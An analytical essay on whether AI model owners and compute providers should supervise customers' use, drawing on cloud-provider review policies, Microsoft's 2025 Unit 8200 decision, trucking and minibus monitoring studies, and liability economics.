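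The rules have also changed quickly. At the start of June, nobody at Amazon read customers' prompts on Bedrock. When Fable 5 arrived a few days later, customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Data from all earlier models had stayed with Amazon. By the autumn, Amazon had stopped supporting any sharing with model owners. Anthropic still requires human review for use of the model, but Amazon's own staff now do it.

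Microsoft's arrangement for Claude is the reverse. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the model even when it runs on Microsoft's machines. Flagged content stays on those machines for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft does the checking itself. An AI system examines a sample of suspicious prompts, and authorised employees look at them where necessary, with a manager's approval for access. For services in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

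The main argument for having the model owner supervise is that it can see patterns across all its customers. These differences weaken that argument, because nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud providers. A criminal group with accounts at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic would leave part of the evidence with each, and Anthropic would not receive the content of the group's use through Amazon. The cloud provider has a different advantage, because it could compare an account's prompts with the activity on its rented servers, if its promises to customers allowed. Amazon and Anthropic could recover much of the lost pattern by exchanging details of banned accounts, without sharing anybody else's prompts.

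The reviewer also decides how fast to respond. Amazon may block an image request immediately if its systems detect apparent child sexual abuse material. For other violations, it usually starts by emailing the address on the account, according to the current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It may suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply. Google Cloud likewise says that its staff may ask the customer for clarification before suspending it. This is fair to a business that has made a mistake but far too slow for the fastest attacks, which the automatic filters have to stop.

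Large customers can often avoid human review. Google exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for most of its own models, unless those customers agree otherwise. Microsoft lets approved customers switch off storage and human review for the models it sells directly, though its automated checks may continue. Cloud providers know these customers well, and most anonymous fraudsters could not get such terms, but the exemptions are harder to defend when the concern is misuse by a large, well-known customer.

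### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In 2025 Microsoft had to decide, without looking at a customer's data, whether that customer was breaking Microsoft's rules. On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The agency was Unit 8200, the army's main electronic intelligence unit. It had stored millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*, by AFSC, a Quaker group that campaigns against the surveillance.

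Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy, and said its standard terms of service prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the services it sold to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, including certain cloud storage and AI services.

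The review used Microsoft's own business records, which Smith said included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. He said Microsoft had never read the ministry's content, because it does not access customers' content in investigations of this kind. The records still supported parts of the Guardian's story, including how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

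The case shows that an owner can enforce a rule against a powerful customer without reading its data. Microsoft checked a credible allegation against records it already held and decided that the match was good enough to act on. Its response was fairly precise. It disabled specific subscriptions, and Smith said its work on protecting Israel's cybersecurity would continue. An owner that could only shut down the whole site could not have limited its response in this way.

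But Microsoft's records did not start the investigation. AFSC says the surveillance had gone on for about three years, during which Microsoft was presumably billing for the storage. A large bill for storage in the Netherlands could just as well have been for backups or maps, and the journalists' sources revealed what the storage was for. An owner that promises not to look at its customers' content therefore depends heavily on people outside the company, such as reporters, whistle-blowers and victims, and should at least make it easy for them to complain.

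The emails and internal documents may have helped more than the billing data, although Smith did not say what they contained. A defence ministry corresponds with account managers and engineers for years. Even after a complaint, Microsoft's method would probably work much less well on the scammer with eight rented chips, who pays by card and perhaps never writes to anybody.

The decision also came late. Smith's message came fifty days after the first report. According to a Guardian article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of that report. The article also cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment. Microsoft stopped the use of its own services, which was all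 it could do, but the surveillance may well have continued elsewhere.

Reading the content would have answered the question faster, but Microsoft's staff would have had to go through the private calls of the people the rule was meant to protect. Doing so would also have shown other governments and companies that Microsoft would open their files after a newspaper report. A reasonable compromise would be an independent inspector who is admitted only after a serious allegation and limited to a few questions. Microsoft would have had to agree on that with the ministry beforehand.

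### Checking work without reading it

Several researchers hope that technology could eventually do the work of inspectors. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, confidential computing could let customers prove facts such as which data they used for training.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 draft, describes a much more ambitious design, meant for rival governments that have signed an agreement on AI but do not trust each other. The draft argues that coarse measures, such as the total number of calculations or the share of computing spent on training, would reveal little about whether a country was keeping the rules, so the design would need evidence of each piece of work.

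Under the proposal, simple devices on the data centre's network would compute hashes of the traffic, which are short codes calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can work backwards from a hash or find different data that matches it. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the data centre's owner would keep the data. The inspector would then choose some hashes at random, and the owner would have to load the matching data into a sealed set of computers. These would check that the data matched the hashes, rerun or analyse the work, and release only the answer to a question both sides had agreed on in advance, such as whether the model was on an approved list.

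Random checks can be very effective against a cheat who must never get caught. If one job in 1,000 breaks the rules and the inspector checks 5,000 jobs at random, the chance of missing every violation is 0.999^5000, or less than 1%. But the sealed computers also have to recognise the violations. They can check fairly easily which model ran, but to detect whether an approved model was helping with fraud, they need a classifier, which makes the same kinds of error as the ones model owners use now. The draft calls forbidden uses of approved models the hardest violation to defend against.

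The paper describing the design is the second version of a working draft, published to attract criticism before anyone tests the system in a laboratory. It describes its analysis of possible attacks as under-developed. The design is meant to use existing parts and add less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware. But it also needs guards or cameras to stop tampering, and the two sides would need a way to tell a faulty device from a cheating government. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement mathematically without revealing the information behind it, would replace the sealed computers if they became practical.

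Companies that rent chips to one another could manage with something simpler. They can sue each other and, unlike rival governments, can usually trust the same chip maker. For example, a chip owner might ask a renter to prove that its misuse filter was running, using the signed software reports that confidential computing already produces. The owner would then know that the renter was checking for misuse, though not what the renter's customers were doing.

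## Whether remote monitoring makes software different from physical assets

A company that leases out trucks does not normally supervise its customers' driving, and few people blame it when one of them causes a crash. Anyone who wants model owners or compute owners to supervise therefore has to explain why their position is different. One explanation is that an owner can watch software, and stop it, from a distance. The argument has five steps:

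1. The owner of a truck or an aircraft cannot cheaply watch how somebody else uses it.
2. The market and the law therefore leave care to the user.
3. The owner of software can watch its use from afar and stop it, at little cost.
4. Someone who can prevent harm cheaply has less excuse for letting it happen, and more reason to prevent it.
5. So the owner of software should supervise its use, even though the owner of a truck need not.

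"Less excuse" is a claim about what an owner ought to do, while "more reason" is a prediction about what it will do if nobody forces it. The prediction holds only if the owner loses something when a customer causes harm. A truck owner often does, because bad driving damages the truck, but it is much less clear that the owner of a model or a chip does.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith made a similar argument about companies that sell products in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2013). The more a seller knows about a product and its users, and the more it can control the product after the sale, the more it may owe to the people the product endangers. It might have to warn them of dangers it discovers later, or be liable for carelessly enabling a customer's wrongdoing. His main example was the connected car, so he expected the same change in physical machines.

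### Computers in American trucks

Trucking offers good evidence on the first two steps, because cheap driver monitoring became common within a few years and the US Census Bureau surveyed truck owners before and after. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, used the surveys to test whether this monitoring changed who owned the trucks.

A truck suffers least wear at a steady, moderate speed, but a driver may prefer to drive fast and take a long break. As long as he arrived on time, his company used to have little way of knowing. One remedy was for the driver to own the truck, because he then paid for the damage himself. Such owner-operators drove 14.6% of American tractor-trailers in 1987, and 21.1% of those that mostly worked more than 200 miles from base, where a driver has the most room to speed and rest. But an owner-operator could refuse the return load that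 the company had found for him, so the two sides wasted time haggling.

On-board computers began to spread in trucks in the late 1980s. A trip recorder cost about $500 and logged a truck's speed, acceleration and fuel use. The company read the log when the truck came back. Baker and Hubbard reasoned that a company with this log had less need for the driver to own the truck, so they expected driver ownership to fall where companies installed computers, especially on long trips.

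Baker and Hubbard's data covered 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987, when almost none had a computer, and 35,204 in 1992, when about a fifth did. Over those five years the owner-operators' share fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. Other things changed too, so the fall alone is weak evidence that computers caused it. Comparing trucks with and without computers in 1992 doesn't settle it either, because a company that owns its trucks has more use for a monitor in the first place. Baker and Hubbard sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as Californian trucks that carried food long distances in refrigerated vans, and checked whether the groups that adopted the most computers also had the largest falls in driver ownership. This method removes the effect of any difference between groups that stayed the same over the five years.

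Owner-operators' share fell most in the groups with the most computers. The main estimates use the 426 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. In these groups, a rise in computer use from zero to 20% was associated with an 8% fall in the owner-operators' share, and a 15% fall on long hauls. A second method, which includes all 3,676 groups by adjusting the shares in the small ones, gives falls of 13% and 17%.

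An unseen change in certain groups, such as in the supply of return loads, might still have encouraged both computers and company ownership. To allow for this, Baker and Hubbard used only the differences in computer use that came from the type of cargo. A company that hauls chemicals, for example, may want records to satisfy its insurer, whoever owns the truck. This method gave a larger effect, a fall in driver ownership of 2.3 percentage points, or about half of the total decline. Baker and Hubbard conclude that the computers account for between a quarter and a half of the decline.

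The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. It nearly vanished when Baker and Hubbard ran a simpler calculation on all the groups, partly, they think, because many groups had no owner-operators to lose. On trips of under 50 miles, groups with more computers seemed to move towards driver ownership, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias in the grouping.

The surveys recorded fuel economy but not how people drove. Among long-haul trucks with company drivers, those with a trip recorder went 0.29 miles further on a gallon than those without a computer. Among owner-operators the gain was 0.13 miles. Recorders also help mechanics maintain the engine, which should benefit both kinds of truck equally, so Baker and Hubbard attribute the extra 0.16 miles to better driving. At $1 a gallon, that saved about $620 a year on a truck that covered 100,000 miles.

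This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ownership. Few owner-operators had trip recorders, and the difference between the two gains is significant only at the 10% level. Company drivers without computers did about as well on long hauls as owner-operators, which is odd if ownership makes drivers careful.

Even so, the study supports the second step's claim about the market. When companies could not monitor their drivers, some used drivers who owned their trucks and bore the cost of driving them badly. Once companies could monitor drivers, they used more of their own trucks.

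### Filling trucks as well as watching drivers

Baker and Hubbard found in a companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, that information could also push ownership the other way. They looked at companies with goods to move, which can either use their own trucks or hire a carrier. They added the 1997 survey and followed 2,773 groups of trucks through all three years.

By then many trucks had a more advanced computer, which recorded everything a trip recorder did and also sent the truck's location and exchanged short messages while on the road. The two devices had opposite effects. In groups where trip recorder use was 20 percentage points higher, the share of trucks in companies' own fleets rose by about 2 points more. In groups where the advanced computer replaced trip recorders on 20% of trucks, hired carriers' share rose by 3 points more.

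Baker and Hubbard explain the difference by what each feature is used for. A company's own drivers often unload and sort the goods as well as drive, and a trip recorder shows how they divide their time. The recorder had no measurable effect for bulky goods that drivers rarely handle. A live location helps a dispatcher find the next load before the truck is empty, which is most useful to a carrier that knows many customers. A further check that allowed for other causes was too imprecise to separate the effects of the two features, and Baker and Hubbard leave open whether the pattern holds outside trucking.

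A cloud company's live records of its rented chips can help it detect misuse, but the company can also use them to find idle chips and fill them with another customer's work. That plausibly makes renting from a specialist cheaper than owning, which further separates the owner from the user. Better information may therefore increase the number of AI systems whose owner doesn't run them, whether or not anyone uses it to supervise.

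### Minibuses in Nairobi

The American companies chose whether to install computers. *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021) instead assigned monitoring information at random to minibus owners in Nairobi, Kenya. Owners there usually hire a driver by the day and set a revenue target. The driver keeps whatever he earns above it, while the owner pays for repairs. According to UC Santa Cruz (2024), this arrangement encourages speeding and reckless off-road driving, and it makes owners so suspicious that good drivers struggle to prove they have done their job.

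In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) put trackers in 255 minibuses and gave half of the owners access to the data through an app for six months. All the drivers knew about the trackers, so any difference between the two groups came from what the owners could see. Owners with the data slightly lowered the daily target they set for drivers. Their drivers worked longer hours and did much less damaging driving, such as leaving the road to get round traffic. Revenue stayed about the same, repair costs fell and profits rose. Some owners also seem to have expanded, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

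Unlike the American computers, the trackers did not change who owned the vehicles. The researchers estimate that the trackers made the arrangement worth $41 more to the average owner and $31 less to the average driver, who had to work harder. Monitoring the use of AI might likewise mainly benefit the company that owns it, while its customers bear much of the burden.

The trackers reduced driving that cost the owners money. *Safer Driving for a Price*, a later study by Schönholzer, Lane and Kelley, tested an incentive scheme on 203 minibuses to improve safety itself. Drivers cut speeding by 29% and harsh braking by 13%, but the improvement soon faded. The researchers think lasting change would need sustained enforcement or stronger incentives.

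### What the law asks of owners who do not drive

American law leaves most of the care to the user. Before 2005, some states made rental companies pay for their customers' crashes simply because they owned the cars. Under the Graves Amendment, codified as *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*, a company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles is no longer liable "by reason of being the owner" for harm its customers do.

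The protection does not apply if the company itself was negligent or committed a crime. A company that rented out a van with bad brakes, or gave the keys to a customer who was plainly drunk, could still have to pay. States can also still require owners to carry insurance, which leaves some money for the victim. A bid to repeal the law failed in 2010 (Automotive Fleet, 2010).

Aircraft owners have stronger protection. *Limitation of liability* (2020), a section of the U.S. Code, makes an aircraft's owner, a lender with a claim on it, or a company that leases it out for at least 30 days liable for an accident only if that party has "actual possession or operational control". Federal rules define operational control as authority over starting, conducting or ending a flight.

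*Court Invokes Federal Statute Protecting Aircraft Owners from Certain Liabilities* (Antonecchia, 2025) describes how a New Mexico court applied the statute. Others were flying a man's plane to its buyer. At a fuel stop, one of them lost control while starting the engine by hand, and the plane hit another aircraft. The owner had approved the flight, but he had not planned the route or given instructions, and he was not there. The court ruled that giving permission to fly does not amount to operational control.

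The aircraft rule can protect even an owner accused of carelessness. In a case described in LDM Law's *District Court Holds That 49 U.S.C. § 44112 Preempts State Tort Claims* (2022), the plaintiffs said that a trust company had failed to repair a plane's defects or warn about its age. The court held that the federal statute blocked their claims. The Graves Amendment would not protect a van rental company that had done the same thing. However, AOPA's *Out of Your Control*, written for private owners, warns that some courts may still disagree about how much the aircraft rule covers.

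An owner with real power over flights can lose the protection. *Escobar v. Nevada Helicopter Leasing, LLC*, a 2019 ruling published by FindLaw, concerned a helicopter crash that killed the pilot. One man owned about 89% of both the leasing company and the tour company that flew the helicopter, and he could cancel flights. The appeals court decided that a jury might find that the leasing company had control, and sent the case back. By then, Congress had changed "control" in the statute to "operational control", which makes such arguments harder, according to Mondaq's *FAA Reauthorization Act Confirms Pre-Emptive Effect of Statute Protecting Aircraft Lessors*.

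Neither statute mentions watching, although the second step of the argument assumes that the law spares these owners because they cannot watch. According to a 1959 Senate report that the Escobar court quoted, the aircraft rule was meant to keep lenders from becoming liable merely because they had a claim on the aircraft. Auto Rental News reports that the rental industry wanted one national standard in place of liability without fault. Both reasons still apply when watching becomes easy. A bank that has financed a hundred airliners can follow them all on a public flight-tracking website, but nobody thinks it should therefore supervise the pilots.

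The exceptions help the argument more. A model owner that provides managed access can refuse any request, which looks much like authority to start and end a flight. The owner of a leased cluster is more like the man in New Mexico, who approved the trip and had no further part in it. These are only analogies, since neither statute covers AI. The Graves Amendment also suggests a way to take the ability to monitor into account without treating software as a special case. An owner would not be liable just for owning the system, but could be liable for ignoring misuse that a careful owner would have noticed.

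### When monitoring pays for itself

An owner that cares only about money will compare the cost of monitoring with what it saves. Let q be the chance that a customer causes serious harm in a given year, H the size of the harm, and d the fraction of it that monitoring would avert. Monitoring that customer then averts expected harm of q × d × H. Let s be the share of the harm that falls on the owner, which depends largely on liability law. Finally, let m be the yearly cost of monitoring the customer, and r the profit the owner loses because some customers dislike the monitoring or get blocked by mistake. The owner monitors if

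s × q × d × H > m + r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 1%, d is 0.5 and H is $1,000,000. Monitoring then averts $5,000 of expected harm a year, and it pays for itself if the owner bears at least (m + r) / $5,000 of the harm.

| Case | Monitoring cost (m) | Lost profit (r) | Share of harm (s) at which monitoring breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical asset, inspected in person | $8,000 | $0 | 1.60, so it never pays |
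| Software, few customers object | $200 | $1,000 | 0.24 |
| Software, free monitoring | $0 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| Software, many customers object | $200 | $6,000 | 1.24, so it never pays |

The $8,000 inspection costs more than the harm it prevents, so it is never worthwhile, even for an owner that bears all the harm. The first two steps of the argument describe this situation, and leaving care to the user is sensible here.

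The low cost of monitoring, $200, is only part of what makes software different from physical assets. Making monitoring free lowers the break-even share, the fraction of the harm an owner must bear for monitoring to be worthwhile, only from 0.24 to 0.20. An owner that bears a tenth of the harm or less won't monitor in either case. Once monitoring is cheap, the owner's decision depends mostly on how much of the harm it bears and how many customers it would lose.

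Monitoring can drive customers away, which can be expensive for the owner. Microsoft, as a customer, restricted its own use of Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention rule. If the owner would lose $6,000 from customers leaving (r = $6,000), it won't monitor even if it is liable for all the harm, although $200 of monitoring would avert $5,000 of harm. Whether that is bad for society depends on where the customers would go. If honest customers would move to an equally good rival, the owner would lose a great deal and society would lose little, so a law requiring monitoring would do some good.

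The harmful customers may switch to a competitor as well. When a fraudster does, the original owner benefits as much as if the fraud had stopped, because later victims will not sue it, but those victims are no better off. A monitoring duty therefore has to cover competitors too, or much of the $5,000 benefit will be a saving for the careful owner with no matching reduction in harm.

### Who pays for bad use

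A truck owner has another reason to monitor, because careless driving costs it money even when nobody gets hurt. The money saved by preventing it belongs on the left of the inequality. On Baker and Hubbard's fuel estimate, a $500 trip recorder saves $620 of fuel a year, so it pays for itself within the first year even if the company bears none of the harm from crashes.

The owner of a chip has no equivalent saving. A chip used to write letters for a romance scam earns the same rent as one used to write product descriptions and wears out no faster, and a model does not wear out at all.

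Owners lose money from some kinds of misuse, and self-interest should make them look hardest for these. A customer who uses a stolen card may leave the bill unpaid, and a rival that trains its own model on Claude's answers takes business from Anthropic. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic also pursue romance scammers and spies, who cost them little directly, so reputation, fear of regulation or conviction must also motivate them. None of these gives owners as steady a reason to monitor as fuel costs do, and a small, obscure host has little reputation to protect.

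A Connecticut rental car dispute shows what happens when an owner can see dangerous use that costs it almost nothing. American Car Rental, trading as Acme, fitted its cars with satellite trackers and charged customers $150 each time they drove faster than 79 miles an hour for more than two minutes. It said the charge was for wear on the car. A state hearing officer, relying on expert witnesses, put the extra wear at about 37 cents, according to FindLaw's *Tracking Every Move You Make*.

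In *American Car Rental, Inc. v. Commissioner of Consumer Protection* (2005), the Connecticut Supreme Court ruled that the company could not charge the $150 fee. The court treated the fee as a penalty because it was more than 400 times the potential damage.

The danger of speeding fell mostly on other people, and the court let the owner recover only its own loss. Without the fee, the company's only financial reason to stop a customer from driving at 80 miles an hour was a loss of 37 cents, plus whatever it might owe after a crash. The regulator called its order against the fee a landmark for consumer privacy, while the company's lawyer said it would probably cost lives, according to Yale Daily News. He may have been right, though the fee was also very profitable for the company. Other rental firms already used satellite tracking to find stolen cars and give directions, according to the Los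 Angeles Times' *Rental Agency Fined Speeding Drivers*, but experts had not heard of any that fined speeders.

### Trucks and cars that report to their owners

The first step of the argument is out of date, because vehicle owners can now monitor their vehicles cheaply. A commercial tracker in Nairobi costs about $600, and although small owners find that expensive, many insurers already require one. In the inequality, a $600 tracker that averted the same $5,000 of harm, and that no customer minded, would break even at a share of 0.12, half the share the software owner needed. If cheap monitoring creates the duty, truck owners have that duty too.

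Even with remote monitoring, software differs from physical assets in two ways. A tracker shows how a van moves but not what it is being used for, so a van carrying stolen goods looks the same as one carrying bread. A model owner with access to its customers' requests can often see their purpose. It can also stop a request without hurting anybody, whereas cutting a van's engine on a motorway might cause a crash, so the van's owner usually has to wait and refuse the next hire.

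Both differences depend on handling the customer's requests, which a compute owner normally does not do. It is closer to a haulage company, because it can measure usage very well but usually cannot tell what the work is for. The argument from remote monitoring is therefore much stronger for a model owner that provides managed access than for a company that rents out chips. A single rule for "software" or "AI" would miss this difference.

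### Published weights and sold assets

An owner who publishes a model's weights has given the model away. The owner could spend $200, $8,000 or more on monitoring and still not know what all the copies are doing.

American law lets a software company keep some rights after delivery. According to Ave Maria School of Law, a federal appeals court held in Vernor v. Autodesk that a user is a licensee and not an owner when the company calls the deal a licence, significantly restricts transfer and imposes notable limits on use. A model owner could write its licence to meet that test, but it would still have to detect any breach.

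Whether the owner can monitor is thus partly the owner's choice, and monitoring technology affects that choice. American companies kept more trucks for themselves once they could see how employees drove them. Similarly, a model owner has good reasons to keep the weights and rent access if it can meter each request, cut off people who don't pay and detect rivals copying its answers. This arrangement is good for oversight because the owner can still monitor use.

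A badly designed duty could lead owners to give up the ability to monitor. In the earlier example, monitoring costs the software owner $200 plus $1,000 in lost profit. Suppose a new law makes the owner bear half of any harm its customers do. Without monitoring, it expects to pay 0.5 × 1% × $1,000,000, or $5,000 a year for each customer. With monitoring, it pays $1,200 for the monitoring and lost profit and $2,500 for its share of the remaining harm, or $3,700 in all, so it monitors. But if the law doesn't cover companies that sell copies or publish the weights, the owner can avoid the whole $3,700 by doing either. It will do so unless renting earns at least $3,700 a year more per customer before these costs.

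Renting the best models to large customers earns far more than monitoring would cost, so a monitoring duty would not persuade Anthropic to publish Claude's weights. A small developer with a mediocre model and thin profits would be more tempted to release its weights to avoid the duty, and a mediocre model is good enough for a romance scammer. Lawmakers who make owners monitor rented models should therefore also require something of owners that release weights, such as testing the model for dangerous uses first. Otherwise owners could gain an advantage over competitors that pay for monitoring by making their own models impossible to monitor.

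## How liability changes the incentive to supervise

An owner that cares only about money will monitor a customer if the owner would bear a large enough share of the harm the customer might do, and liability law largely sets that share. Making owners liable could therefore lead them to supervise more, but economists who have studied such liability, for products such as guns and for online platforms, support it only under certain conditions.

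### Users who cannot pay

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) models a dangerous product that can hurt people other than its buyer. Competing makers can build it more safely, and buyers can use it more carefully. If buyers can pay for all the harm they do, the law should hold only them liable. Buyers will then take care, pay extra for a safer product, and stop buying it if it is worth less to them than its price plus the harm to others.

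Many buyers, however, can't pay for all the harm they cause. If these buyers are otherwise alike, Hay and Spier recommend residual liability, under which the buyer pays as much of the damages as it can and the maker pays the rest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a start-up runs a service on a model it rents. The service could cause $10 million of harm, and the start-up has only $2 million to pay for it. A safeguard costing $50,000 a year would cut the yearly risk of that harm from 2% to 1%, preventing $100,000 of expected harm. But it would save the start-up only $20,000 (1% of $2 million), so the start-up skips it. If the model owner is liable for the other $8 million, the safeguard saves the owner $80,000, and the owner will demand it.

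| Expected yearly cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Damages the start-up pays | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Damages the owner pays | $160,000 | $80,000 |
| The safeguard | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $150,000 |

The owner can add its own expected damages to its fee instead of forcing the start-up to adopt the safeguard. The fee is then $80,000 lower for a customer with the safeguard, and the start-up saves $100,000 in total by spending $50,000. The higher fee also closes down services that earn less than the damage they are expected to cause. A service that earns $100,000 a year would continue if it faced only its own $40,000 of damages, but not if it had to cover the full $150,000. Ball's safe harbour, which would protect certified developers from most lawsuits over misuse, would leave the victims to bear the missing $8 million.

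The start-up should still pay first. If the owner paid the whole $10 million, the start-up would lose nothing in an accident. With $2 million at stake, it will at least buy any equally effective safeguard that costs less than $20,000, whether or not the owner is watching.

The owner can demand the $50,000 safeguard only if it can check that the start-up is using it. Otherwise every customer would claim to have the safeguard and pay the lower fee. Hay and Spier assume that makers can't observe or control how buyers behave, so in their model residual liability leads to safer products and a price that reflects the harm, but buyers remain too careless. They contrast makers with employers, who can supervise their staff and dismiss the bad ones. The case for residual liability is therefore stronger for a model owner that provides managed access, which is more like an employer, than for one that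 has published its weights, which is more like a gun maker.

### When residual liability backfires

Residual liability can do more harm than good if dangerous customers care less about price than safe ones. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 customers, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. If only customers are liable and none can pay, the price is $10 and everyone buys. The total benefit, after subtracting production costs and harm, is about $296.

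If makers are liable for the harm, they have to charge $13, which includes $3 for the average harm per customer. The safe customers leave because that is a cent more than they will pay. Only the dangerous customer remains, so the price rises to $310 and the total benefit falls to one cent.

Something similar could happen with AI. A romance scammer who takes thousands of dollars from each victim will hardly notice if a $20 subscription goes up to $30, but a student may cancel. Hay and Spier also found that, when the dangerous customers care less about price, a given amount of harm is a weaker reason for residual liability if a few customers cause most of it. A few customers probably do cause most of the harm from AI misuse. If the dangerous customers care more about price, though, a higher price drives them away first, and residual liability works better than leaving all the liability with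 customers.

In the $10 example, the maker can't tell the customers apart. A model owner that can read requests can often tell who the scammer is and close that account without charging the student more. A small host that knows only its customers' card numbers has much the same problem as the maker. Making it liable for everything its customers do could raise prices for honest customers without removing many dishonest ones.

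Residual liability can also backfire when makers can't tell which customers are able to pay for their accidents. Customers who can't pay cost more to serve, because the maker has to cover the damages. Makers would like to charge them more, so these customers pretend they can pay. In Hay and Spier's model, makers therefore sell two versions of the product. One has sensible safety features and a price that includes the expected damages. The other is extremely safe and expensive to make, but its price includes no charge for damages. Customers who can pay for their accidents choose the extremely safe version, and the rest don't find it worth the money.

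The solvent customers therefore buy more safety than they need. Residual liability is still better if enough customers can't pay, but worse if nearly all of them can. With AI, a bank might accept a model so restricted that it refuses many of the bank's ordinary requests, because that model is cheaper. This seems a smaller problem for AI than the one with prices, since a bank can easily show that it has money and a start-up can show an insurance certificate.

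Taxes or compulsory insurance could also make prices reflect the harm, but Hay and Spier point out that neither by itself would lead makers to design safer products or buyers to take more care.

Hay and Spier leave open how far up the supply chain liability should go. The man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 filled a rented Ryder truck with fertiliser and diesel fuel from a Conoco station, and they ask whether all three suppliers should have paid. An AI system has a similar supply chain, and dividing the bill equally could remove the incentive that liability was meant to create. If the model owner, the cloud provider and the owner of the chips each owed a third of the start-up's missing $8 million, the $50,000 safeguard would save each of them only about $27,000, so none would insist on it alone. They could agree to share the cost, but it is simpler to make one of them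 liable for the whole shortfall, and the best choice is the one that can check on the start-up most cheaply.

### Raising prices or auditing customers

Hua and Spier modeled an online platform that connects firms with users and can both charge the firms and audit them. An AI model's owner is in a similar position when it serves many operators. Some of the platform's firms are safe and others harmful, and it can't tell them apart without an audit.

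Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an accident by any operator would cause $100,000 of harm. A safe operator earns $30,000 from the service and has a 10% chance of an accident. A harmful operator earns $50,000 and has a 60% chance. The harmful operator causes $60,000 of expected harm and earns only $50,000, so removing it would make society $10,000 better off.

Whether a higher fee can keep the harmful operators out depends on how much they can pay in damages.

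| Damages an operator can pay | Highest fee a safe operator would accept | Highest fee a harmful operator would accept |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $28,000 | $38,000 |
| $60,000 | $24,000 | $14,000 |

If operators can pay up to $60,000 in damages, a $24,000 fee keeps the harmful ones away because they expect to owe so much. If operators can pay only $20,000, any fee low enough to attract the safe ones also attracts the harmful ones. When operators can pay less than $40,000, a fee can't separate the two groups, so the owner has to find the harmful operators by auditing.

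How much the owner audits depends on its own liability. Suppose operators can pay $20,000 in damages and the owner charges a fee of $28,000, the most a safe operator will accept. If the owner removes a harmful operator, it loses that fee but avoids a 60% chance of having to pay damages.

| Owner's liability for each accident | Expected damages for a harmful operator | Owner's gain from removing it | Amount of auditing |
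|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | –$28,000 | None |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $2,000 | Too little |
| $63,333 | $38,000 | $10,000 | Right |
| $80,000 | $48,000 | $20,000 | Too much |

The owner audits the right amount when it gains $10,000 from each removal, as much as society does. That happens when its liability is about $63,000, less than the full shortfall of $80,000. If the owner had to pay the full shortfall, it would audit too much because it would ignore the $10,000 of profit that the harmful operator loses when removed.

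This reason for limiting an owner's liability is sound for risky but honest businesses, such as a start-up with a clumsy medical chatbot. It is weak for fraudsters, because there is no reason to count the money they take from victims as a benefit to society. For harm from fraud, the owner should probably pay the full shortfall.

Audits are also sometimes wrong. An owner that removes a safe operator loses that operator's fee, so it audits less, and Hua and Spier conclude that the best level of liability is then at least as high as it would be if audits were always right. In their model, the fee equals everything a safe operator earns, so the owner bears the whole loss. But a real company that lost its access by mistake would usually lose much more than the fee, so owners are likely to worry too little about mistakes.

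Hua and Spier also considered platforms such as Amazon, where users can refuse to buy. If users understand the risks, bear all the harm themselves and can see how carefully the platform audits its sellers, the platform will audit enough without being liable, because it would otherwise lose customers. But liability helps if users can't see the auditing, even when they understand the risks perfectly. Outsiders know very little about how thoroughly model owners check their customers, and most victims of scams have no dealings with the owner, so market pressure will usually be too weak.

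### Strict liability or negligence

A law could make owners pay for harm even if they were careful, which is called strict liability, or only if they were negligent. In *Platform Liability Rules*, Hua and Spier (2023) compared the two rules for platforms that earn money from their users and from selling advertising or data. They found that either rule leads platforms to take the right precautions, but the choice of rule affects how many people use the service.

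If users pay for the service and the victims are bystanders, more people use it under negligence than under strict liability, probably because a careful platform owes the bystanders nothing and has no damages to add to the price. If the service is free and the victims are its own users, more people use it under strict liability, presumably because they know they will be compensated. In the remaining cases, use is the same under both rules.

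Model owners have two kinds of customer. Some are businesses that pay for access, and the people hurt by misuse are often strangers, so a negligence rule would encourage more use. That is good only if the extra use is worth more than the harm it does to strangers. A free chatbot that gives its own users dangerous advice is more like the second kind, where the customers themselves are harmed.

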